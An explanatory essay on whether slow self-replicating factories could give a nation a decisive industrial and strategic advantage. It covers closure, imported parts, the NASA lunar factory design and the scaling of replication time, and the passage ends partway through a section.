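# Whether slow, large-scale self-replicating factories still give a decisive industrial advantage

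## What a self-replicating factory is and what counts as a decisive advantage

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that can together build a working copy of the whole set from raw materials and energy. Each copy can build further copies, so the number of factories grows exponentially for as long as materials, energy and space last. Some versions use microscopic machines that copy themselves in minutes, but a factory made of furnaces, lathes and robot arms would need months or years. Such a slow factory would give its owner a decisive advantage only if the owner could outproduce everyone else and the greater production were enough to defeat them.

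Elon Musk claimed in February 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would become the first "von Neumann machine", a common name for a machine that copies itself, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). Binder (2026) calculated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its output about once a year.

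### The basic terms

A kinematic replicator is a physical machine that copies itself by making and assembling parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey of the field, uses "kinematic" to exclude "mere patterns of information", such as computer viruses, which multiply without new hardware.

A self-replicating system need not be a single machine. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how automation could speed up physical production, predicts a set of factories whose machines each make parts for other machines, with only the whole system able to reproduce itself. It says a robot that builds another robot, as Musk's claim suggests, is unlikely.

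The seed is the smallest initial set of machines from which a self-replicating factory grows. Freitas (1981) put the seed for a proposed factory on the Moon at 100 tons.

A factory's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and control that it supplies itself. To test for closure of parts, Freitas and Merkle imagine taking the factory apart and ask whether it could have made every part. If it could not, replication stops whenever the outside supply of the missing parts stops. Closure has to refer to a particular product. Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, which the company began building in 1918, took in ore, limestone, coal and rubber and made its own iron, steel, glass, tires and engines. That gave it nearly complete closure for cars. It also made tractors and naval vessels, but it did not make another River Rouge.

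Doubling time is the time in which productive capacity doubles. If every factory takes a year to build a copy, the original keeps working and the copy starts building at once, then the doubling time is one year. The growth rate is the continuous rate r in

capacity = initial capacity × e^(rt),

with t in years. Capacity has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, which happens at t = 0.693/r. A one-year doubling time therefore means r = 0.693 per year. (An accountant would report the same growth as 100 percent a year. The continuous rate is lower because it compounds at every moment and not once every December.)

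### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine replication in lectures in 1948 and 1949. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, his machine moves around a stockroom of loose parts, following instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts together one by one until it has built a copy of itself.

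The tape has to describe the whole machine, including the tape itself, so it seems to need a description of itself within that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this by having the machine use the tape twice. The machine first follows the tape as instructions to build everything except the tape's contents. Then it copies the tape mark by mark, without interpreting it, and switches the offspring on.

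The same machine can also build other things. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical account of this early work, credits von Neumann with the first general-purpose manufacturing replicator, whose building unit makes any machine described on a tape, including a copy of itself. Most of the economic and military interest in replicators comes from this generality, because capacity grown by copying can then switch to other products. The design left out a great deal, including an energy supply and a means of repair, and it relied on finished parts already lying around it. Von Neumann died in 1957 before building it or even fully designing it.

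An early example in fiction is Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", published in November 1955. It describes a nationwide system of automatic factories that make consumer goods and small replicas of themselves. At the end, a nearly ruined factory shoots out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories.

A year later the mathematician Edward F. Moore made the first known proposal for putting such machines to work, in an article for *Scientific American* that Freitas and Merkle reprint at length. Moore doubted that anyone would build von Neumann's machine, which he thought useless except as a demonstration. He proposed "artificial living plants" instead. They would stand on the seashore, run on sunlight, and extract nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from seawater, and silicon and perhaps iron from the beach. Each plant would make these materials into wires, gears, pipes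 and tanks, then assemble the parts into another plant. People could harvest the plants for their materials, as they harvest cotton or mahogany.

Moore also acknowledged that it would be much simpler to design an automatic factory that only made magnesium. But he argued that the returns from such a factory would be smaller, because its output would be constant while that of his plants "would grow exponentially". With a reproduction time of one year, he noted, there would be more than a billion plants after 30 years, and people would have to stop them before they filled the oceans and the continents.

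Hardware has lagged far behind. In 1998, a conference on evolvable systems offered $1,000 for any self-replicating machine that its maker could demonstrate on the spot, and nobody entered. Freitas and Merkle, who report this, knew of only a handful of working large-scale devices in 2004.

### Making goods and making factories

Moore's reply to his own objection is right, but how much it matters depends on how long a factory takes to copy itself. Suppose a factory can build another in one year. If it only makes goods, there is still just one factory after twenty years, and it has made twice as many goods as it had after ten, which is linear growth. If instead each factory builds another every year, there are two factories after one year, four after two and 1,024 after ten.

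With a five-year copying time, there are four factories after the same ten years. The table adds a two-year case and, for comparison, the doubling time of national economies in recent history, which is roughly 30 years according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

| Doubling time | Growth rate r (per year) | Capacity after 10 years | Capacity after 30 years |
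|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.693 | 1,024 times | about 1.07 billion times |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 32 times | 32,768 times |
| 5 years | 0.139 | 4 times | 64 times |
| 30 years | 0.023 | 1.26 times | 2 times |

Slow replicators multiply along the same curve as fast ones, but take longer. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), an early popular book on molecular nanotechnology, describes a microscopic replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds. If only the original makes copies, it has made 36 after ten hours. If the copies also make copies, there are over 68 billion. If each copy took a year instead, it would take 36 years to reach the same figures. That would give rivals time to do a great deal, which ten hours would not.

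Copying also delays production, because a factory can't make other goods while it is building factories. Suppose an owner wants as many goods as possible within ten years. If copying takes one year, nine years of copying yield 512 factories, which make 512 factory-years of goods in the final year. A single factory that never copied itself would make ten. If copying takes five years, the owner can copy once and then run two factories for five years, but this also yields ten factory-years of goods, the same as not copying at all.

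If the owner can divide capacity freely between copying and making goods, the best time to stop copying is 1/r years before the deadline, or about 1.44 doubling times. An owner whose deadline is nearer than that will make more goods by not copying at all. Whether a doubling time is slow therefore depends on how long the contest lasts. In a decade-long rivalry, a one-year doubling time is fast, and a five-year doubling time is close to useless.

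### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for winning such a contest outright is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the wording Forethought quotes, an actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

This is a demanding standard. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the advantage depends on the situation, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party may have to be safe from attack, including attacks that nobody can mount yet. By that measure, a country that could destroy its rivals but would be destroyed with them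 has no decisive advantage, and having the world's largest economy is not enough either.

The argument that self-replicating factories could lead to such an advantage contains three claims that people often treat as one. *The Industrial Explosion* goes in one sentence from fast industrial growth to the possibility that the leading nation gains a decisive economic and military advantage, although a good deal has to happen between the two.

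**Growth is exponential.** This is an engineering claim that closure is high enough, and resources plentiful enough, for copies to keep making copies. Exponential growth alone gives nobody an advantage. If one economy is eight times the size of another and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size a century later, a point Forethought illustrates with the United States and Britain. This holds whether the shared doubling time is thirty years or one.

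**Growth is faster than that of rivals.** If A and B are the starting capacities of two economies, their ratio after t years is

(A/B) × e^((r_A − r_B)t),

so only the difference between the growth rates moves it. The difference need not be large. An economy that doubles every 12 months gains a factor of four in ten years over one that doubles every 15 months. But a lead of this kind lasts only while the difference does, and rivals who obtain the same machines can grow at the same rate. (An earlier start also produces a lead, even at equal rates.) The evidence for this second claim therefore has to concern the rivals: what they can build or steal, and how soon.

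**The lead is enough to dominate.** This claim is about war and politics. Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity and that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more doubtful in a discussion of Bostrom's chapter under Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He was considering a single firm, and thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's productive assets by force than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

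One side can also dominate another without a lead in production. Another participant cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies largely explained the victories. Both descriptions fit the history, and in both the Spaniards won by means other than making more goods than the Aztecs.

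### Why a conservative design matters

Drexler coined the term "clanking replicators" for replicators made from ordinary machinery, to contrast them with assemblers, molecular machines that would build products by placing individual atoms or small groups of atoms. A clanking replicator would be a network of factories spread across the landscape, in which robots assemble robots, make the parts, and run the mines and generators. Drexler thought this workable but cumbersome, and he expected assemblers to arrive before industry became fully automated. Forethought instead puts autonomous robot factories first and nanotechnology later.

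Assemblers would be far faster than large replicators, which Freitas and Merkle expect to take comparatively long to copy themselves. But the assembler's speed comes from a design calculation. Drexler's figure of a thousand seconds per copy assumes a machine of a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second, a rate he supports by comparison with fast enzymes. Living cells already replicate with molecular machinery, which gives him a serious argument that something like this is possible. Their existence does not establish that an artificial assembler could build nearly anything an engineer might design, at that speed, and a reader who doubts this can reject any strategic conclusion that depends on it.

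The argument for a conservative design needs no prediction about untested chemistry or materials, because engineers already know how furnaces, lathes and generators behave, how much power they draw and how they wear out. The factories of the United States, taken together, are even a sort of existence proof, since they can evidently produce more factories. As a researcher named Friedman puts it in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, "where else did they come from?" On a smaller scale, Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, estimates that one machinist would need about a year to build a second machine shop with the tools of the first. He checked the figure with a professional machinist and calls the result weak evidence that it is not wildly off.

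Both examples include people. Freitas and Merkle count an economy that produces all of its own structure as self-replicating whether humans or computers control it. But needing human workers would limit its growth. If the number of factories doubles every year and each needs its own workers, the workforce must also double every year, and no human population can grow that fast. Binder gives the shortage of workers as the main reason present economies grow so slowly, and his one-year doubling time assumes that machines do all the work of production. In August 2026, he wrote that AI systems were not yet close to doing everything human workers can do. The conservative case therefore includes one large untested premise, that machines can run the factories without human workers.

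Estimates based on known methods can set a minimum for how fast an automated industry could grow, since better technology would only raise the rate, but they don't guarantee anyone a lead. If a rival developed a replicator that doubled in a month, an owner of factories that double in a year would soon be behind.

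## Factory designs and the parts a factory cannot make for itself

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored a ten-week study of automation in space at the University of Santa Clara. One of the teams designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon out of lunar soil, and later designers still start from its plan. The study's published report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), explains why the team wanted the factory to copy itself. Human workers on the Moon are expensive and in danger, so the factory should run without them. But any factory eventually wears out or uses up the ore around it, and construction crews would have to return to replace it unless it could build its own successor.

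### The lunar factory, step by step

The factory begins as a 100-tonne seed, a mass that Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe as a trial value. It was very roughly the payload of four Apollo landings, and some of the equipment could not shrink much further. For example, the smallest workable acid-leaching plant has a mass of about one tonne, and the seed carries two of 1.25 tonnes each. The team also chose the one-year copying time as a target, rather than deriving it from the speed of the machines, and then estimated what machines and power would meet it. The power estimates ran from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with 1.7 as the nominal figure.

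Setup takes the first year. Robots assemble a small solar array and three radio beacons that the vehicles use to find their position. Five paving robots melt leveled soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. The rest of the factory is built on this floor, in a disc 120 meters across under a roof of solar cells.

From then on, mining robots resembling front loaders dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc and haul it to hoppers at the factory's edge. The chemical plant separates the soil into minerals with electric fields, then extracts the elements from them with hydrofluoric acid. The robots fill in the inner side of the pit with the waste, which gives the factory ground to expand onto.

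Industry at the time had perhaps 300 techniques for making parts, and the team kept four, according to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report. A casting robot makes a plaster mold, either from a stored pattern or by carving, and molten aluminum alloy fills it. A laser cuts and smooths the castings. Vapor deposition, which condenses metal vapor onto a surface, produces thin sheet for mirrors, solar cells and wire. An extruder draws molten basalt into insulating fiber. The team assumed an average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, which means the seed contains a million parts. The casting robot therefore has to form a mold every 30 seconds all year. If the design uses each kind of part about a thousand times, a thousand patterns are enough, and together they weigh only 100 kilograms.

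In the assembly area, robots take parts from a warehouse and join them into larger units. Mobile robots carry these to the rim of the disc and install them. The factory can keep growing this way, or it can build a new seed and send it elsewhere.

Factories that work together can multiply faster than factories that each build their own copy. One factory takes a year to build a second, two take half a year to build a third, three take a third of a year to build a fourth, and the growth rate approaches 1 per year, a doubling time of 0.69 years. Freitas and Zachary calculated that after ten years at that pace, output would reach about a million tonnes a year, and after 18 years it would pass 4 billion tonnes, roughly the world's industrial output at the time of their calculation. They call this the optimum case, since it eventually requires millions of factories to share the work of building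 a single new one.

They also addressed the objection that a surrounded factory has no room to build, so growth would slow from exponential to quadratic if only the factories at the edge could expand. They replied that transport corridors through the complex would keep the inner factories supplied and working.

### How the team argued for closure

Freitas and Zachary divide closure into three requirements. Matter closure means the factory can process every material and make every part it needs. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so. Information closure means it can direct all the work itself. A factory that operators on Earth control remotely could have the first two but lack information closure. Freitas and Merkle report that the team aimed for 100 percent closure in materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily in information, which left room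 for human supervisors.

For materials, the team had a calculation. The extraction ratio of an element is the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

extraction ratio = (element's share of the factory) / (element's share of the soil × fraction recovered)

If an element makes up 1 percent of the factory and 0.1 percent of the soil, and the chemical plant recovers 93 percent of it, the ratio of soil mass to factory mass is about 10.8. The same batch of soil can yield each element in turn, so the element with the highest ratio determines how much soil the factory has to dig. Freitas and Zachary ran the calculation for three lists of materials. The last column scales their results to one 100-tonne copy.

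| List of materials | Elements | Soil per kg of factory | Soil per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What American industry consumed, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tonnes |
| Average nonfuel consumption ("demandite") | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tonnes |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |

All three lists pass 90 percent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Nearly all the digging is for the rare elements that make up the last tenth. A designer can import these or do without them. The team did without them wherever it could, which cut the list to 18 elements. The ratios would be lower on Earth, where mines start from ore in which the metal is already concentrated, but a short list would still save a great deal of work.

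The case for parts closure is much weaker. Proving it would take a complete inventory of the factory, down to the screws and washers, and a demonstration that the four processes could make every item in the right numbers within a year. The team estimated that such an inventory would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, and did not compile one. Instead, it took a general list of the parts in ordinary machines (bolts, shafts, springs, pipes, gaskets) and argued that its processes could make each type. The appendix fairly describes this as a plausibility argument.

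There is also a mathematical condition. Making a part may require a new tool, and that tool has parts of its own, which may require more tools. If each kind of part adds m new kinds on average, the full list is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

times as long as the original one, provided that m is less than 1. A design that starts with 1,000 kinds of parts ends with 2,000 if m is 0.5 and with 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Only a full design would reveal the value of m, so the condition explains what closure requires without establishing that the lunar factory has it.

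The general parts list did not cover electronics. The team allotted seven tonnes and 20 kilowatts to a chip-making plant, the item later designers have found hardest to believe.

### What it costs to import the rest

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space put attainable closure at 90 to 96 percent for factories that did not have to copy themselves. Engineers call the remaining 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts". These are mostly light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

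Suppose that imports make up 4 percent of the mass of every copy. After ten doublings, a 100-tonne seed has become a complex of 102,400 tonnes. Of that, 102,300 tonnes are new, and 4 percent of the new mass is 4,092 tonnes, about 41 times the mass of the original seed. For a seed of mass M and an imported share f, total imports after n doublings are

f × M × (2ⁿ − 1).

The first doubling needs only four tonnes of imports. The tenth needs 2,048, which is half of the total.

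The factory can therefore keep growing exponentially only if its imports grow at the same rate. If copying takes a year and suppliers can deliver at most 100 tonnes of vitamin parts a year, the supply is sufficient for five years. From the sixth year on, it limits the complex to 2,500 new tonnes a year, so after ten years the complex has reached 15,700 tonnes instead of 102,400. Improving closure enough to halve the imported share postpones the limit by only one doubling.

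Measuring by mass also understates the dependence, since the missing 4 percent may include most of the parts that are hard to make. In a contest between countries, a complex that gets its chips from a rival can grow only until the rival stops selling and the stockpile runs out.

### A seed that cannot copy itself at first

A seed with full closure is heavy, and a lighter one needs more and more imports. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center try to avoid both problems by starting with equipment that can't copy itself and improving it over six generations. Their plan was also designed for the Moon.

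In Metzger and colleagues' model, one initial set of equipment has a mass of 7.7 tonnes. It contains small excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth operate remotely. This set builds a second generation from poor alloys, so the new machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same job. Later generations refine better metals, then make plastics and chemicals. They also build more of their own electronics, from 90 percent in the third generation to 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and all of it in the sixth. The researchers compare this to starting with machines of the 1700s and working forward to the 2000s, except that engineers on Earth already know how each step goes.

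"Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization" models two versions of a lunar industry. Both build a new generation of equipment every two years and would take about 20 years in total. In the slower version, rockets land a total of 12 tonnes of equipment, and the industry ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes from Earth grow to as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The main difference is that the slower version runs its manufacturing equipment at half the rate. This makes its final industry about 250 times smaller, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either total.

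Other assumptions matter nearly as much. In both versions, printers make half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial machines at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial speed, each generation could take ten years, though Metzger and colleagues think casting parts in printed molds would make up the difference. If the solar cells supply power for 40 percent of each lunar month instead of 70 percent, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. If the robots work at a third of the expected speed, the mass to be landed rises from 41 tonnes to about 83. The model also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators on Earth, and Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough.

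They avoid the term "self-replicator" because it suggests a complete set of machines in one place that builds another complete set somewhere else, while actual industries are networks. A single laboratory on the Moon could make chips for every other site, so the industry could double several times before it needed a second one. This makes closure easier, because only the network as a whole has to be able to make everything.

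Metzger and colleagues also point out a national security risk. They write that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead" over any nation that started later with the same capability. This follows if both economies grow at the same rate and neither runs out of room to expand.

### Simpler parts, or people in charge

Another way to reach closure is to simplify the parts until the factory can make them all. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery rejects building a chip plant on the Moon because a modern one costs around $10 billion and relies on some 30 complex processes. He would instead wire vacuum tubes, which switched and amplified currents in early computers, into simple artificial neurons. His group at Carleton University in Ottawa used a circuit of two such neurons to steer a desktop robot around obstacles, but avoiding obstacles is a very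 small part of running a factory. The factory would also have to do without present-day computers, software and efficient solar cells.

Ellery treats the electric motor as the key component, since lathes, pumps, vehicles and 3D printers are largely arrangements of motors. If a printer could make a complete motor, he argues, it could make almost any machine. His group's first attempt used wires that contract when heated, but the printed plastic parts had too much friction. A version in aluminum and steel worked, but turned only about once a second. The group then switched to a conventional motor and printed the steel layers of its core, but the struts between the layers would let stray currents through. Winding the coils and assembling the motor remained separate jobs.

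He concluded in 2016 that there "appear to be no fundamental hurdles", and that organization, control and logistics would be as challenging as the components. In an interview for *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, he said he expected a working printed motor within months but thought the electronics would probably take much longer. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) still presented a design, running from a list of lunar materials to printed components.

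Ellery's design deliberately imports one material, salt from Earth, because its chemical processes need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon. The factory would recycle the salt. Ellery offers the import as a safeguard against uncontrolled copying, since withholding the salt would stop the machines from multiplying. But an enemy who could cut off the supply could also stop them.

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, thinks that a fully self-replicating factory may need technology that is centuries away, so he proposes one run by astronauts on the site or operators on Earth. The factory makes its own simple machines and gets the most complicated ones from Earth. Shubov counts it as having doubled when its mass, power supply and output of machines have all doubled, even if it hasn't produced an exact replica.

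He argues that ordinary machinery is fast enough by comparing a machine's mass with the mass of what it makes. A 25-tonne machine for steel pipe makes its own weight in pipe in two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. Most metal has to pass through several machines, so he estimates that shaping and assembly together take 12 to 20 days. Mining and smelting take additional time.

Shubov acknowledges that the guided factory, like any factory that needs workers, can grow only as fast as its staff. If staffing stays proportional to the factory's size, a seed run by ten people would need 10,240 after ten doublings. He also estimates that, even with people in charge, designing the equipment for shaping and assembly could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

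### What engineers have built

Nobody had built a self-replicating factory when Shubov wrote in 2021, and none of the robot plants that opened in 2025 and 2026 can replicate itself.

Some much simpler devices do copy themselves. Freitas and Zachary cite machines from the late 1950s that could replicate in highly specialized surroundings. But von Neumann pointed out that self-replication becomes trivial if the starting parts are complex enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

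RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, is the best-known machine that makes some of its own parts. It can print its plastic components, but according to Ellery it can't make its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors, and it can't assemble itself.

Robots have helped to make robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would build other robots, supervised by 100 people. FANUC expected the plant to have 200 workers within five years, less than a tenth of the usual number for its output. An earlier Japanese government study described a hypothetical factory where ten people would do the work of 750, and listed "self-reproduction" among its goals.

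The recent plants build humanoid robots. In 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory, described in its *BotQ*, whose first line could make up to 12,000 robots a year. heise online's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots* reported that the process would be largely automated, and Xataka On reported that Figure's robots would help make others. In 2026 Figure said it had delivered over 350 of its third-generation robots and had raised production from one a day to one an hour in under 120 days. These numbers measure output, but not how much of the work robots did.

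*Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, April 2026) describes a line in China that produces a humanoid every 30 minutes, with automated vehicles delivering the parts. A line in Foshan opened in March 2026 as China's first fully automated one, but according to the industry blog Xpert.Digital, a weaker source, people there still wire the delicate electronics, adjust the workstations and clamp the finished robots into their test harnesses.

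The Chinese company UBTECH opened a larger plant in Liuzhou in September 2026 under the slogan "robots making robots". It can make 10,000 humanoids a year, one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTECH's own humanoids unstack, load and carry materials there alongside human staff. Final assembly uses other equipment, including robot arms, power-assisted manipulators and rotating workbenches, according to a company statement reported by 曹 (2026) in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*. The humanoids therefore mostly move things, while specialized machines and people do the more delicate work. This is consistent with *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), published by bdnews24 that August, in which industry executives said the machines still struggle when a task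 departs from the programmed routine.

None of these machines or plants has copied itself from raw material. RepRap needs plastic, bought components and a person to assemble them. The robot plants make robots, which are only one of the many things a second plant would need. UBTECH's ten minutes is the interval between finished robots, not the plant's doubling time. The doubling time is how long the plant and its suppliers would take to build another plant and another set of suppliers with robots doing the work, and no company has tried this.

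### Whether only a whole economy can copy itself

An old objection is that perhaps nothing smaller than a large industrial economy can reproduce itself, and the lack of a working example supports it. A lathe needs bearings, the bearings need special steel and grinding machines, and the grinding machines need chips. Engineers can add a machine to make each missing part, but that machine may need other parts the factory cannot make. Only large industrial economies have clearly managed to make all the parts they need. Freitas and Zachary admit that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

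Taken literally, the objection is too strong. Much of an economy makes food, clothing and entertainment for people, and a factory without workers needs none of these. Only some machines make other machines, and many of their products are variants that a designer could standardize. The lunar factory's list of 18 elements, compared with 84 for American industry, gives some idea of how much a designer might leave out. But the list comes from a paper design without a full parts list, so we can't tell from it how small a real system could be.

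Importing the difficult parts works well while a factory complex is small, because it takes only a tiny share of what the world produces. It works badly at the size that would matter for world power. If a complex as large as the rest of the world's industry doubled every year and imported 4 percent of its mass, its suppliers would have to double their output of chips and precision parts every year too, growing as fast as the complex itself. Imports can start the growth, but the owner has to replace them before the complex gets anywhere near that large. Metzger and colleagues plan for this replacement, and their model depends on it succeeding.

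Simplifying the parts lets a factory make them itself, but the resulting machines perform worse. Ellery's power system, for example, would turn only about 10 percent of its heat into electricity. A complex with such equipment needs more collectors and more metal for the same output, so it takes longer to double. That may be acceptable for an isolated site on the Moon, but in competition with an economy that has modern chips, the slower doubling could outweigh the benefit of independence.

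If the smallest workable seed turns out to be close to a whole industrial economy, a company or a small country could not start from a few hundred tonnes of machinery and overtake everyone. A large industrial state, however, would already have most of the seed. It would still need machines that can do the work people do there now.

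## Why larger machines take longer to copy themselves

A machine's replication time is the time it takes to make one working copy of itself. This is also the doubling time if every copy starts copying immediately. Small machines generally have shorter replication times than large ones, mainly because of geometry, so a seed made of smaller machines can generally grow faster.

### The scaling argument

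Imagine shrinking a workshop, with all its machines and their parts, to half its length, width and height. Building a copy still takes the same number of cuts, lifts and turns, but each tool has half as far to go. If the tools move at the same speed as before, every operation takes half the time, and so does the whole copy. Replication time is therefore proportional to length. Mass rises with the cube of length, so

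replication time ∝ mass^(1/3).

Freitas and Merkle report that when two replicators share a design, one with 1,000 times the mass of the other is expected to take ten times as long to copy itself.

The assumption of equal speed is reasonable for ordinary machinery. The stress in a spinning wheel depends on its rim speed and the density of its material, but not on its diameter. How fast a lathe can cut steel depends mostly on the steel and the cutting tool.

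Adding more tools is not the same as shrinking them. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, analyzes replication time in terms of three quantities, which amounts to

replication time = s / (n × a),

where s is the number of basic operations it takes to build the machine, n is the number of working units such as robot arms, and a is the number of operations each unit performs per second. A second arm doubles n, but if the machine also becomes twice as complex, s doubles too and nothing changes. Shrinking the machine raises a and leaves s alone. Specialized tools can also help, because a tool that does one job may be both simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm.

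The mass in the cube-root rule is the mass of one self-copying unit. A thousand small workshops weigh a thousand times as much as one, but they double in number just as quickly.

### Organisms and machines on one chart

Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, over a range of nearly 20 orders of magnitude. The line through their points is

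replication time in seconds = 1.78 × 10⁷ × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4).

Replication time rises with the quarter power of mass rather than the one-third power, so 1,000 times the mass means only 5.62 times the replication time. Biologists have linked the quarter power to the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply living tissue. Engines and electric motors have no such networks and follow the one-third power. Freitas and Merkle leave open which exponent self-copying machines would follow.

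The table compares the line with some of the machines they discuss, including a self-copying space probe that Freitas designed and a colony of desert robots that the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed in 1995.

| Machine | Mass | Time on the trend line | Designers' or estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert robots | about 20 kg | 1.2 years | 4.6 months |
| 3D printers | 200–500 kg | 2.1–2.7 years | 1–3 months |
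| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle describe the robots, the factory and the probe as close to the line, but a tenfold miss looks small on a chart that covers so many orders of magnitude. For a country in an industrial race, it is the difference between doubling every year and doubling every decade. The probe has only 4.4 times the mass of the lunar factory but takes 54 times as long to replicate.

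The chart also combines different measures of replication time. In the underlying data, Freitas and Merkle use the length of pregnancy for mammals, the time to first flowering for trees and the time between cell divisions for bacteria. Most of the figures for machines come from proposals.

Size is only one influence on replication time. A small robot that assembles copies of itself from LEGO parts is much faster than the line predicts, because it is simple and starts with finished pieces. A machine that starts with dirt has far more to do. The chart supports the broad claim that larger machines replicate more slowly, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular factory would take one year or ten.

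### A machine shop in a box

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes Carl Feynman's Autofac, the most detailed attempt to exploit the scaling rule with ordinary metalworking. The Autofac would look like a metal shed about a meter across, weigh about 50 kilograms and run on three kilowatts of electricity.

A two-armed robot 30 centimeters tall is inside, surrounded by machine tools about a fifth of normal size. The tools include a computer-controlled mill and lathe, a grinder, an oven for hardening steel, a press, and machines for drawing wire and rolling sheet metal. Attachments wind motors, roll screw threads and make ball bearings.

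To start a copy, someone feeds a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts through a door at one end. The robot builds a second shed against the other end, then spends about a month making the tools to fill it. The process leaves a second Autofac and a can of scrap and used lubricant. Feynman expects each machine to make at least seven copies before it wears out.

AI models in a distant data center would control the robot, using existing programs that plan projects and compute the paths of cutting tools. When the models could not solve a problem, a person would answer their questions. But if the number of Autofacs grows exponentially, the human help available to each one has to shrink just as fast. Feynman proposes passing each answer on to every Autofac, though he is not sure how to update the models quickly enough.

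He estimates that the materials an Autofac needs are, by weight, 92 percent steel, 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 percent everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels, insulation and all the electronics. He got these proportions by scaling down the material use of the American economy. He calls the last 2 percent, about a kilogram per machine, the "starter pack" and would go on importing it. A billion Autofacs would need a million tonnes of starter packs.

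Feynman's estimate of the replication time starts from his figure of one machinist-year for a full-size shop, which he got by subtracting the cost of the steel from the price of the machines and treating the rest as wages. Tools a fifth of the size work five times as fast. A robot that never stops works about four times as many hours as a person. He then doubles the result because the robot is clumsier than a machinist:

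1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

Shrinking the tools speeds up copying by only a factor of five. A full-size shop with equally clumsy robots working around the clock would take about six months to copy itself by the same method.

At 100 tonnes, the NASA factory has 2,000 times the mass of an Autofac. The cube root of 2,000 is 12.6, so by the cube-root rule the factory should take 12.6 times the Autofac's five weeks to copy itself. That is about 1.2 years, close to the one year that the NASA team aimed for.

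The match illustrates the rule, but it isn't evidence for it. The NASA figure is a target, and Feynman's five weeks is an estimate for a machine nobody has built. The machines also do different jobs, since the Autofac starts with steel and bought electronics, while the lunar factory starts with soil and makes its own power equipment. The lunar factory is also a collection of machines, most of them much lighter than 100 tonnes, rather than a single giant Autofac. The match depends on the exponent too. Scaling up Feynman's estimate with the quarter-power from Freitas and Merkle's chart would give about eight months. Their line also gives 1.5 years for a 50-kilogram machine, about 15 times Feynman's estimate.

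### Where the rule breaks down

The cube-root rule describes tools that move, so it fits machining and assembly best. Heating and cooling favor small machines even more, because the time heat takes to pass through a solid rises with the square of its thickness. A casting one-fifth as thick cools about 25 times as fast.

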